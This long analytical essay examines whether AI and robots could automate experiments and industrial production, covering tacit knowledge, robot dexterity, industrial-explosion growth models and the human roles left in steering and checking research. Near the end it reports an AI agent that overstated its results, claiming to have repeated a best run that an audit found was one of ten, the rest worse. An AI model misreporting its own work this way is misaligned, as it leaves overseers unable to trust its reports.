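Researchers who doubt that robots can take over often point to *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that its holder can't fully put into words. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice, told Nautilus that "you go based on vibes". Surgeons navigate by the point where two joints in the skull meet, but it looks different in every mouse, and she struggled to explain to an undergraduate how to adjust for that. Beginners can spend half an hour just fixing the mouse's head in a frame. If they take too long, the anaesthetic wears off and they have to start again.

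In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None had succeeded from published descriptions alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Collins later explained that some of the electrical leads had to be short. The early builders didn't know this, but those who copied the layout of a working laser got it right anyway.

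A robot that learns from examples doesn't need a description of the skill it is learning. The lack of a description was a strong reason to doubt that a skill could be automated when programmers had to specify every movement. But computers have since learned from photographs to recognise faces, even though people can't explain how they do it themselves. Collins's laser builders also learned largely by copying something that worked, and a robot could do the same.

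Robots can also learn some of these skills by trial and error. Bai and colleagues used an AI agent to get a robot to load samples into a chemical analyser designed for human hands. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer without forcing it and position a plate with an error of less than a millimetre. The agent practised in simulation and on the real drawer, using cameras and force sensors to correct its movements. It then saved successful procedures as programs that the robot could repeat without the agent. Another robot with similar enough equipment can load these programs instead of learning the task from scratch, as a student has to with mouse surgery.

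Mouse surgery would be a much harder test than a drawer, because a mouse may respond differently each time and may not survive a clumsy attempt. The surgeon may also have to wait weeks for the tissue to heal before finding out whether the lens is in the right place. A robot could learn from recordings of surgeons instead, but video doesn't show how hard they press. And when a scientist invents a new technique, there is nobody to copy at first. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect that laboratory automation will take a long time and that people will teach robots for years, but not to think that robots can never do the work.

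### How dexterous robots are

Engineers usually teach a robot a delicate task by steering it through the movements many times. A neural network then learns which movement to make from the camera images. The robot can improve further through practice and human corrections. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, combined these methods in 2025 to train robots to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. It reported that learning from practice more than doubled the robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

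Robots can practise much faster in simulation, but what they learn there doesn't always work on real objects. Bai and colleagues could often transfer movements through open space directly from simulation to a real robot, but gripping and inserting things needed more practice on the real robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still treats the transfer from simulation to real robots and the robots' reliability as major challenges.

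Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record physical data such as the forces on a pipette. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from.

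Robots do much worse on tasks they haven't practised. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, an AI model that controls a robot arm, succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, up from 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried one of Physical Intelligence's models on simple tasks in their own laboratory without any extra training, and it typically succeeded between 20% and 50% of the time. Both results are old for a fast-moving field, and neither involved laboratory tasks. But laboratory work needs much higher success rates, because errors accumulate. If each of the 19 stages in the quantum-dot experiment worked 95% of the time, and any failure ruined the run, only 38% of runs would succeed. At 99% per stage, 83% would.

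Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors, so robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people. Goldberg told Nautilus that Lee's plan to switch to humanoid robots within three years was "science fiction" and that engineers are "not even close" to human dexterity. Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol added that a humanoid body doesn't make a robot's hands dexterous, and a laboratory could just as well use a dexterous arm hanging from the ceiling.

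Lee then said she had meant robots that could do some of the work. She expects full human dexterity in five to ten years, which is closer to Goldberg's view than her original plan suggested. She has robots to sell, so her estimate could easily be optimistic. Brooks's argument about touch is persuasive for mouse surgery but less so for laboratory work in general. Many tasks don't need a human-like hand, and the robot that learned to open the drawer used force sensors as well as cameras. Laboratories can also redesign experiments to suit clumsy machines. Ginkgo does this by putting everything on plates, but its low yields on those plates suggest that redesigning an experiment can change the result.

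### Delays that robots can't remove

Robots can't shorten the time that cells and chemical reactions need, but that time was a small part of Ginkgo's project. Six successive 20-hour incubations added up to five days of a six-month project. Most of the remaining time went on work that better automation could speed up, such as preparing supplies, fixing problems and working through hundreds of plates. In a study of ageing in mice, by contrast, researchers have to wait for the animals to age, and a mouse can live for two or three years. Robots could feed and monitor a thousand mice at once, which would make the result more precise but wouldn't produce it any sooner.

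Clinical trials have the same limit. Robots might one day take all the blood samples, but trials would still need human patients to take the drug.

Some experiments need a facility so large that the world has only one. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which is already highly automated, electronics and software select which particle collisions to record because there are too many for people to sort through. Physicists still waited 15 years from the project's approval in 1994 to the first collisions in 2009, and most of that time went on designing, building and repairing the machine. Robots might have shortened the wait if they could make magnets and install them in a tunnel, but the ability to run every experiment on a laboratory bench would have helped little.

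## Could industry grow without human workers?

Even if robots could run every experiment, someone would still have to build the laboratories, the instruments and the robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if machines did that work too. An *industrial explosion* is a rapid rise in physical production driven by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. It matters for research because some fields can't speed up much without far more experimental facilities.

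Davidson and Hadshar, at Forethought, expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it almost immediately, but making millions of robots would take years even if someone had already designed a perfect one. They call their work "a rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

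Some researchers expect industry to automate physical work in three stages. At first people do the work under AI direction, then robots replace them, and eventually microscopic machines do the building.

### People working under AI direction

*AI-directed human labour* means people doing physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and suggest what each should do next. AI could reorganise whole factories or coordinate thousands of people on a building site. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at cognitive labour. Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years.

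They multiply three rough estimates and round the result down from 12:

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose cognitive labour is no longer useful move into physical work |

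All three estimates look high. The "best workers" are roughly the top one in 700, so a twofold gain requires AI to bring everyone up to that level or beyond. Good instructions can prevent mistakes and wasted time, but they do less to improve strength, stamina or manual skill. Workers may also refuse to wear a camera all day. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people could lose some of their freedom in exchange for higher productivity.

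The threefold gain from better organisation is the hardest to believe. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American statistics showing that a factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory. Only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management and the use of information technology. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors. Closing a third of the gap would raise the average factory's output by about 17%.

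The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Davidson and Hadshar look at more exceptional firms and think AI might run a factory better than any human manager. But Davidson and Hadshar probably also count some of the gain twice, because well-run firms tend to have good workers, and part of the gap between firms is due to that.

Doubling the number of manual workers wouldn't double output unless the new workers also had machines to use. If labour accounts for 60% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is 1, twice as many workers with the same machines would produce about 1.5 times as much. Factories that now run a single shift might do better for a while.

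Gains of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.5 would multiply to a 2.7-fold increase instead of a tenfold one. These numbers are guesses too, but a 2.7-fold increase would still match more than 30 years of growth at 3% a year.

There is little direct evidence about how well AI can direct physical work. In a randomised trial with 153 laboratory novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect in either direction, including a doubling of the success rate.

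The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the help fell well short of the continuous monitoring that Davidson and Hadshar imagine. We also can't infer much from novices about experienced technicians, who might need only one missing piece of information to succeed. But novices are a reasonable stand-in for office workers who move into manual jobs. Most of the novices failed with or without AI, which suggests that these office workers would need a lot of training.

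Skilled people already carry out experiments that AI has chosen. In the Robin project and at Ginkgo Bioworks, AI decided what to test, but people worked out most of the practical details. AI systems have also tried managing small businesses. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand. This is only his impression, but he expects AI to transform industry, so he has no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

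### Robots that build robots

Human workers are limited in number and speed, however well AI directs them. Davidson and Hadshar expect these limits to create strong demand for robots that can do the work instead. If robots and other machines could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, they could make more of themselves without human help.

Factories could divide the work of making robots, so no single robot would need to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and a third the steel for both. Many early robots might look roughly like people, because most existing equipment suits human bodies. Later factories could use robots of whatever shape works best.

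Industry is still far from being able to grow without human workers. About 4 million robots work in factories worldwide, and Davidson and Hadshar note that the most recent doubling of that number took six years. They estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, most of them for companionship or entertainment.

Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. Davidson and Hadshar give a range of $30,000 to $150,000, while Binder's technical work puts current models in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binder's August article mentions a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree for about $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. A low price doesn't mean a robot can do a worker's job, so these figures mostly indicate what the hardware might cost if someone solved the problem of controlling it.

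Production of humanoid robots could grow quickly if demand were high enough. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, considers 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots if converted. American car factories switched to making military aircraft in the Second World War, but the aircraft industry already knew how to build planes that worked.

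To estimate how fast the number of robots could double, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of factories and equipment with the value of their output. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to add as much value as that capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

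Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as a very good worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also requires new factories, which take a year or two to build, so they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. At the end of their appendix, they give a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

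### How fast robot production could accelerate

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a *learning curve*, which relates a product's cost to the total amount made. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of a robot to halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

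Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Starting from 100,000 robots, 30 doublings would take just under six years and produce about 100 trillion robots, and by then the number would be doubling every few hours. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 100 trillion robots, each using as much power as a human body, could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

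That shouldn't be taken literally, because with the most favourable learning curve they consider, the same method gives a doubling time of less than a second. They therefore look to animals for a more sensible limit. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but not that an industrial economy could achieve it, since making more robots also requires building chip factories.

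Construction delays make a big difference here. The third part of Binder's series explains why with a simple model. Suppose each working machine makes *a* new machines a year, and each new machine starts work only after a delay of τ years. If the number of machines grows at a steady rate g, then:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of one year and machines that each make one machine a year, the growth rate g is about 0.57 a year and the number of machines doubles every 15 months. If the machines become 100 times as productive but the delay stays the same, the number doubles every two and a half months, which is only six times faster. Cheaper robots would therefore help much less than one would expect from the learning curve unless construction also became faster.

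### Binder's input-output calculation

Davidson and Hadshar's method treats all manufacturing output as if it could be used to build new factories. A biscuit factory adds value, but biscuits can't be used to build factories. Binder accounts for this by counting what each industry needs from every other industry.

He uses *input-output tables*, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and so on each industry buys. Wassily Leontief developed the technique in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

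A two-sector economy shows how the method works. Imagine that it has only a steelworks and a machine shop, and that both use the same kind of machine:

- In the steelworks, one machine makes 40 tonnes of steel a year.
- In the machine shop, one machine turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year.
- Every year, 10% of all machines wear out.

With 100 machines, the best arrangement is 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the machine shop. The steelworks then makes 800 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for 80 new machines. Ten machines wear out, so the economy gains 70, or 70%. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished and the two sectors stay in proportion, the total doubles in almost exactly a year.

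Putting more machines in the steelworks would leave some steel unused, while putting fewer there would leave the machine shop short of it.

Machines need workers, so real economies don't grow like this. There's little point in making extra machines if nobody is available to operate them. Suppose every machine has a robot operator that costs a tenth as much as the machine and wears out at the same rate. The doubling time then rises only to 1.1 years. Even if the robot costs as much as the machine, the doubling time rises only to 2.3 years.

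For the whole economy, Binder solves the equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of what each industry produces in a year. The term Ax covers materials used up in production, Dx replaces equipment that wears out, and gBx provides new equipment so that every industry can grow at the rate g. He looks for the largest possible g, which is 0.7 in the example. His figures cover 402 American industries using 2017 production methods.

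In his August article Binder concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, and in well under two years even with construction delays. If it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how each complication affects the result. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from the growth rates there:

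| Assumptions, added one at a time | Factories keep today's hours | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

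The cost of robots hardly matters here, because robots would be a small share of the economy's equipment. How long factories run each week and how much people consume matter far more.

Other methods give broadly similar results. 80,000 Hours describes a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 lead to growth of about 30% a year, enough to double output about every two and a half years. That is slower than most of Binder's figures, but about ten times the world economy's current growth rate.

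Binder's calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots, so growth could also be faster. In the third part of his series, he estimates that using existing methods better suited to cheap labour could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery. If robots made labour almost free, the old mill could be the better design. An automated factory could also do without offices, canteens and personnel departments.

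### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at these rates only if it makes the right mix of goods, which the American economy currently doesn't. Machinery accounts for about 1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from about 5% of output to nearly 20%.

In the second part of his series, Binder calculates the quickest route from the current mix to the faster one without letting anyone's consumption fall. He uses electricity and other utilities to measure progress, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. With realistic delays, utility output takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. If the economy invests only 30% of its output and construction delays last a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years. The number of robots grows from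 almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

Demand for human workers would probably rise during this period. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. So even on his account, people would probably do much of the work to build the first automated industries.

The real transition would probably be slower than in Binder's model, which assumes a planner who knows what every industry will need and always invests in the right one. Real companies would build too many of some factories and too few of others, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked before investing. Binder accepts that a slow start could add time, though he also thinks industry may already be more automated when AGI arrives.

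### Does AGI bring capable robots?

Commenting as djbinder, Binder says his calculation assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. The calculation therefore leaves out the hardest problem. In a forum post introducing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair summary of the calculation, though Binder argues separately that AGI would lead to capable robots.

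He thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require it to reason about space and predict how objects move. He adds that the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

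These examples are good evidence that a machine doesn't need human-like hands to do skilled work. They are much weaker evidence that AI could control the machine, because everyone who used those arms and hooks had a lifetime's experience of handling objects. An AI might be able to design a gearbox but not tell when a bolt is about to snap. Current robots perform poorly on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that skill at cognitive labour doesn't automatically bring skill at handling objects.

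AGI would probably still speed up robotics a great deal. It could design better robots, write better simulations and analyse every failed attempt. Some of the learning would take time because it would need real robots handling real objects, but it's hard to see why it would take many decades. The gap between AGI and capable robots could plausibly be several years. That matters a lot for forecasts of the first years after AGI, but much less for whether progress will always need human labour.

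### Tasks left to people

Binder argues that if robots could do almost every task, the few left to humans would slow growth much less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

This only works if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. Most of them can sweep floors, but very few can align the mirrors in a chip-making machine, and training more would take years. If only a fifth of the displaced workers could learn the task, its workforce would grow from 5% of all workers to 24%, and production could grow less than fivefold before the task ran short of workers.

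An economy that doubled every year would reach even the 20-fold limit in a little over four years. If nobody had automated the last tasks by then, human labour would again limit growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. The only reason Binder gives to think AI would automate them in time is that an enormous amount of AI would be working on the problem.

He is more convincing about jobs that people prefer humans to do, such as babysitting and singing. Those jobs could stay human without slowing industrial growth, because an economy doesn't need them to make steel.

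### Chips, metals and energy

Twice as many robots with twice as many tools and factories should produce about twice as much. Economists call this *constant returns to scale*, and steady exponential growth depends on it. But the Earth's land and ore don't double when industry does. If output rises even slightly less than the number of machines, growth gradually slows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the theory behind explosive-growth forecasts partly because of limits of this kind, though it still expects AI to speed up technological progress.

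Computer chips may be the first serious shortage. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that factories for the most advanced chips are so complex, and their equipment takes so long to make, that extra money might not speed them up much. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the industry in detail and that there might be a bottleneck hidden inside a larger category in his tables.

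The reader has the stronger case, at least for the early years. A chip factory can stop because it lacks one part that costs almost nothing compared with the whole economy, and a table with 402 industries can't show every such part. Another commenter suggested using older types of chips, which are easier to make. That would help if AI could run on them cheaply enough.

Metals look like a less serious constraint. Copper is probably the most important one, and the average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.25% copper, which would double the equipment needed for each tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though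 the equipment would be somewhat bulkier. Binder expects poorer ores to add only about a week to the doubling time over the first several doublings.

Some rarer elements are harder to replace. *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of the same post, discusses dysprosium, which helps magnets in electric motors withstand heat. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times the mass they wanted. Motors can use other magnets, but those are much weaker. Binder wrote these appendices with a lot of help from AI and calls them less polished than his main text, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

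Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building an economy five times today's size with current methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, while only about 1,500 billion remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Industry would therefore have to switch largely to electricity. Using projected 2030 costs, he finds that the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17 with an all-nuclear grid, or to 18 or 19 with solar power and batteries. His solar figure includes only four hours of storage, and he agreed with a reader that a reliable supply would need more.

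Shortages like these would probably slow an industrial explosion without preventing one. Several could occur at once, and redesigning a product around a different metal or building a new kind of power station takes time. But even an economy that doubled every three years would be growing far faster than any large economy ever has.

### Who would buy the output, and who would allow it?

Another reader asked whether there would be enough demand for all these goods. At first this wouldn't be much of a problem. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, growth would depend on people wanting much larger things, such as space colonies, or on competition between countries and companies. People might well decide at some point that they had enough.

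Governments could also stop robots from spreading, though Binder doubts they could do so for long, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and rival countries would be afraid of falling behind.

He may be underestimating how much a small permissive country would depend on other countries. It would need chips, machine tools and dozens of minerals, and could hardly make all of them itself at first. A few large economies that agreed to restrict robots could refuse to sell it what it needed. They would find it much harder to hold each other to the agreement, particularly if they thought a rival was secretly building automated factories.

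Rules on construction could have a larger effect than outright bans. In his third part, Binder assumes that AGI eliminates the time spent on permits and other regulation. But people who live near a proposed mine or power station might not want it approved faster, even if robots could build it cheaply.

### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar's final stage involves machines that build things on the scale of atoms. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this "atomically precise manufacturing". The main reason to want such machines is that small things can usually reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, while rats take weeks. A smaller object also has more surface for its weight, so it can take in materials faster.

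Smaller machines might let industry grow faster even if they aren't microscopic. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. He argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small factories could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. His estimate is rough, and very small machines might be hard to make accurately or repair, but engineers could start testing the idea with existing technology.

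Atomic-scale factories are much more speculative. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but they make only a limited range of materials and can't build things like jet engines. Davidson and Hadshar rely mainly on the engineer Eric Drexler's theoretical work, especially his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. They think AI might develop the technology before an industrial explosion begins, in which case growth could be much faster from the start. Even then, people or machines would have to build the first atomic-scale machines with ordinary equipment and run experiments to find out whether they worked.

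## Would any human work remain essential?

Even if robots eventually run the laboratories and build the factories, growth might still depend on people to decide what to make and check that it works. Restrepo's model implies that growth wouldn't depend on people, because machines eventually do all the work it requires.

### People or computing power

In the model, people and computing power can both do any kind of work. The amount of a task that gets done is:

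human labour + (computing power ÷ α)

The number α (alpha) is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. It varies by task, and an infinite α means that no amount of computing power is enough. Restrepo treats physical work the same way, counting the energy that machines use as part of "computing power". He assumes that AGI eventually makes α finite for every task, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

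*Bottleneck work* has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, advancing science and making decisions. *Supplementary work* is useful, but the economy can keep growing while its amount stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps even academic economics.

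Machines eventually take over every bottleneck. For example, if people did all the maintenance on power stations and machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep growing but the number of maintenance workers wouldn't. Maintenance would hold the economy back more and more, and an extra hour of it would become ever more valuable. Having a machine do that hour of work may be extremely expensive, but the cost is finite, so eventually the hour would be worth more than the machine costs and the power company would switch. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so people can go on doing it.

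This argument gives no date for the switch. If α is large enough, it could be centuries away.

### Falling share, steady wage

Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, an extra worker is worth only the computing power he or she saves. In a hypothetical economy where replacing one worker for a year takes ten units of computing power, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year, no employer would pay a worker more than $50,000 a year. Competition between employers would keep the wage from falling much below that, because hiring a worker frees ten units of computing power for other uses.

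| Units of computing power | Income from computing power | Total wages | Labour's share of income | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 million | $5 million | 50% | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $5 million | 9% | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 billion | $5 million | 0.1% | $50,000 |

In this scenario, wages fall from half of all income to a thousandth, even though nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with 10²¹ now. By his highest figure for a human brain, eight billion brains together perform about 10²⁸. The 10⁵⁴ estimate is extremely speculative, but labour's share of income would become tiny long before computing power came close to it.

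Wages could stay above zero and still be low. If better software cut the computing power needed to replace workers in one trade from ten units to one, the wage in that trade would fall to about $5,000.

### Research without researchers

Restrepo also applies the model to science. Discoveries get harder as technology advances, and a number β (beta) measures how quickly. To keep technology improving at a steady rate, research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology does. While people do the research, effort can grow only as fast as the number of researchers, so long-run progress depends on population growth. Once machines can do all of it, effort grows with computing power instead:

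growth of technology = growth of computing power ÷ β

growth of output = growth of computing power + growth of technology

If computing power grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40%. This could continue even if the population were shrinking. Growth becomes explosive only if the growth of computing power does. Restrepo thinks science should get priority for scarce computing power early on, because discoveries make all later computing power more productive.

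The model leaves out the time that experiments take. In it, doubling computing power immediately doubles the amount of research done, even if that research is a ten-year study of ageing. It is therefore very useful for judging whether progress needs people, but of very little use for estimating how much physical experiments slow progress down.

### What if computing power runs short?

Thompson and colleagues think growth could stop depending on people even without AGI as Restrepo defines it. Machines would only need to do enough tasks for output to keep growing, not every task. For example, machines might never replace athletes, because people pay to watch humans struggle, but the economy can grow without more athletes.

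They are less confident that computing power will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms for language models, developed between 2014 and 2023, were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power. But algorithms have limits too. If both kinds of improvement slow down, each further increase in computing power will cost proportionally more, and people could remain cheaper than machines at many tasks for a long time.

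In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) works out what that would mean for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, take machines far more computing than things people find hard, such as algebra. In Bara's version of the model, people stay in essential physical tasks if either computing power stops growing before there is enough to replace them, or α is infinite for at least one of those tasks.

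Bara presents this as relaxing Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same amount of computing power to automate, but Restrepo assumes only that each task takes a finite amount. A big gap between thinking and physical work therefore delays his result without changing it. In the paper's own numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as thinking. Machines take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, and by year 100 labour's share has fallen to zero.

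The 92-year figure isn't useful as a forecast. Bara estimates the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second, but the example starts with 10²² a year, which is about 30 million times less. Starting from the per-second figure, machines could take over the physical work after about six years. If the workforce is also raised from the example's half a million to a more realistic 3.5 billion, it would take about 50 years.

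A permanent limit on computing power would restrict automation and preserve a role for human workers, but it would also slow growth. In Restrepo's model, growth would gradually fade if neither computing power nor the population increased.

An infinite α, meaning that no machine could ever do the task at any cost, is hard to believe for physical work, since human workers do it with brains that use about 20 watts. If such a task did exist, labour's share of income would stay constant, as Bara finds, only if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work were exactly 1. With the lower elasticities that most economists prefer, the people who did that task would eventually earn nearly all income and would limit growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

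| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Machines take over all bottleneck work | α is finite for every bottleneck task, and computing power grows without limit |
| Labour's share of income tends to zero | The same, and computing power grows much faster than the population |
| Wages stay above zero | Computing power stays scarce, so hiring a person frees some of it for other uses |
| People stay in essential physical work | Computing power stops growing too soon, or α is infinite for at least one essential task |

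Better candidates for an infinite α are tasks in which it matters that a *person* does the work, however capable the machines are.

### Choosing what to research

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly et al., 2026) describes six projects in which AI agents did much of the technical work in a University of Maryland physics laboratory. In one, an agent searched for pulse sequences that would make quantum sensors more precise. It got stuck after about three hours, so a person told it to consult the literature. The largest single improvement of the project followed.

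The agent later passed the problem to another AI model, which found a sequence with an error 753 times lower than the published one the group was trying to beat. But that was on the measure the group had chosen at the start. When the group added random variation of the kind found in real materials, the record-breaking sequence did worse than the published one, while another sequence with a lower score beat the published one in every test. (All of this was in simulation, and the group is planning a laboratory test.)

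So the search was only as good as the measure it optimised. That seems to favour keeping people in charge, though the agent itself had flagged that the highest-scoring sequence was no longer the most useful. Reed and colleagues find that agents still lack scientific "taste", by which they mean the ability to judge which questions are worth asking and when to give up.

It seems AI could learn this kind of taste, since there is a long record of which research proved valuable. According to The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, people will steer research until AI knows better than they do which scientific questions they want answered. AI could take a while to reach that point, but the need for people to steer research isn't permanent.

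Some people expect scientists to become *principals*, who commission research from AI and set its terms. A principal doesn't have to be a person, though, except perhaps at the very top, where somebody has to want the result. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes markets in which AI agents and human researchers trade data, laboratory time and other scarce resources, and either can be a principal. For example, an AI might draw up a research plan and commission an analysis from a hospital, which could give the job to its own AI or to a human expert.

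Human goals could be essential to progress, in the sense that research without them might benefit nobody. But they might rarely limit its pace, because wanting something takes very little labour. A single request to cure a disease could keep a million machines busy for years.

### Checking the results

Checking takes much more time. Reed and colleagues found that detailed checking by people was essential in all six projects, and that it generally replaced technical work as the step that limited progress. Similarly, scientists in the survey reported spending part of the time AI saved them on checking its output. But the six projects all came from one laboratory and used AI tools that the group built itself, and Reed and colleagues didn't measure how long the checking took.

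In one project, an agent set up an instrument that uses a diamond sensor to detect signals from atomic nuclei. Working unsupervised, it took 3.2 hours to get from an uncalibrated instrument to useful measurements, a job that takes about ten hours of an expert's full attention. The agent then claimed to have repeated its best result. An audit rejected the claim because that result was one of ten runs at the same settings, and the other nine were less precise. The audit also found that the agent had stopped adjusting one setting while the results were still improving.

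The audit was part of the group's own AI framework, so machines seem to have done at least some of that checking themselves.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed". They argue that the cost of getting AI to do things is falling fast, but the limits of human time and experience keep the cost of checking its work from falling as quickly. As the gap widens, companies are tempted to use work that nobody has checked. Some of this work will do well on every measure without being what anyone wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility" and fear an economy in which official output soars while real benefits shrink.

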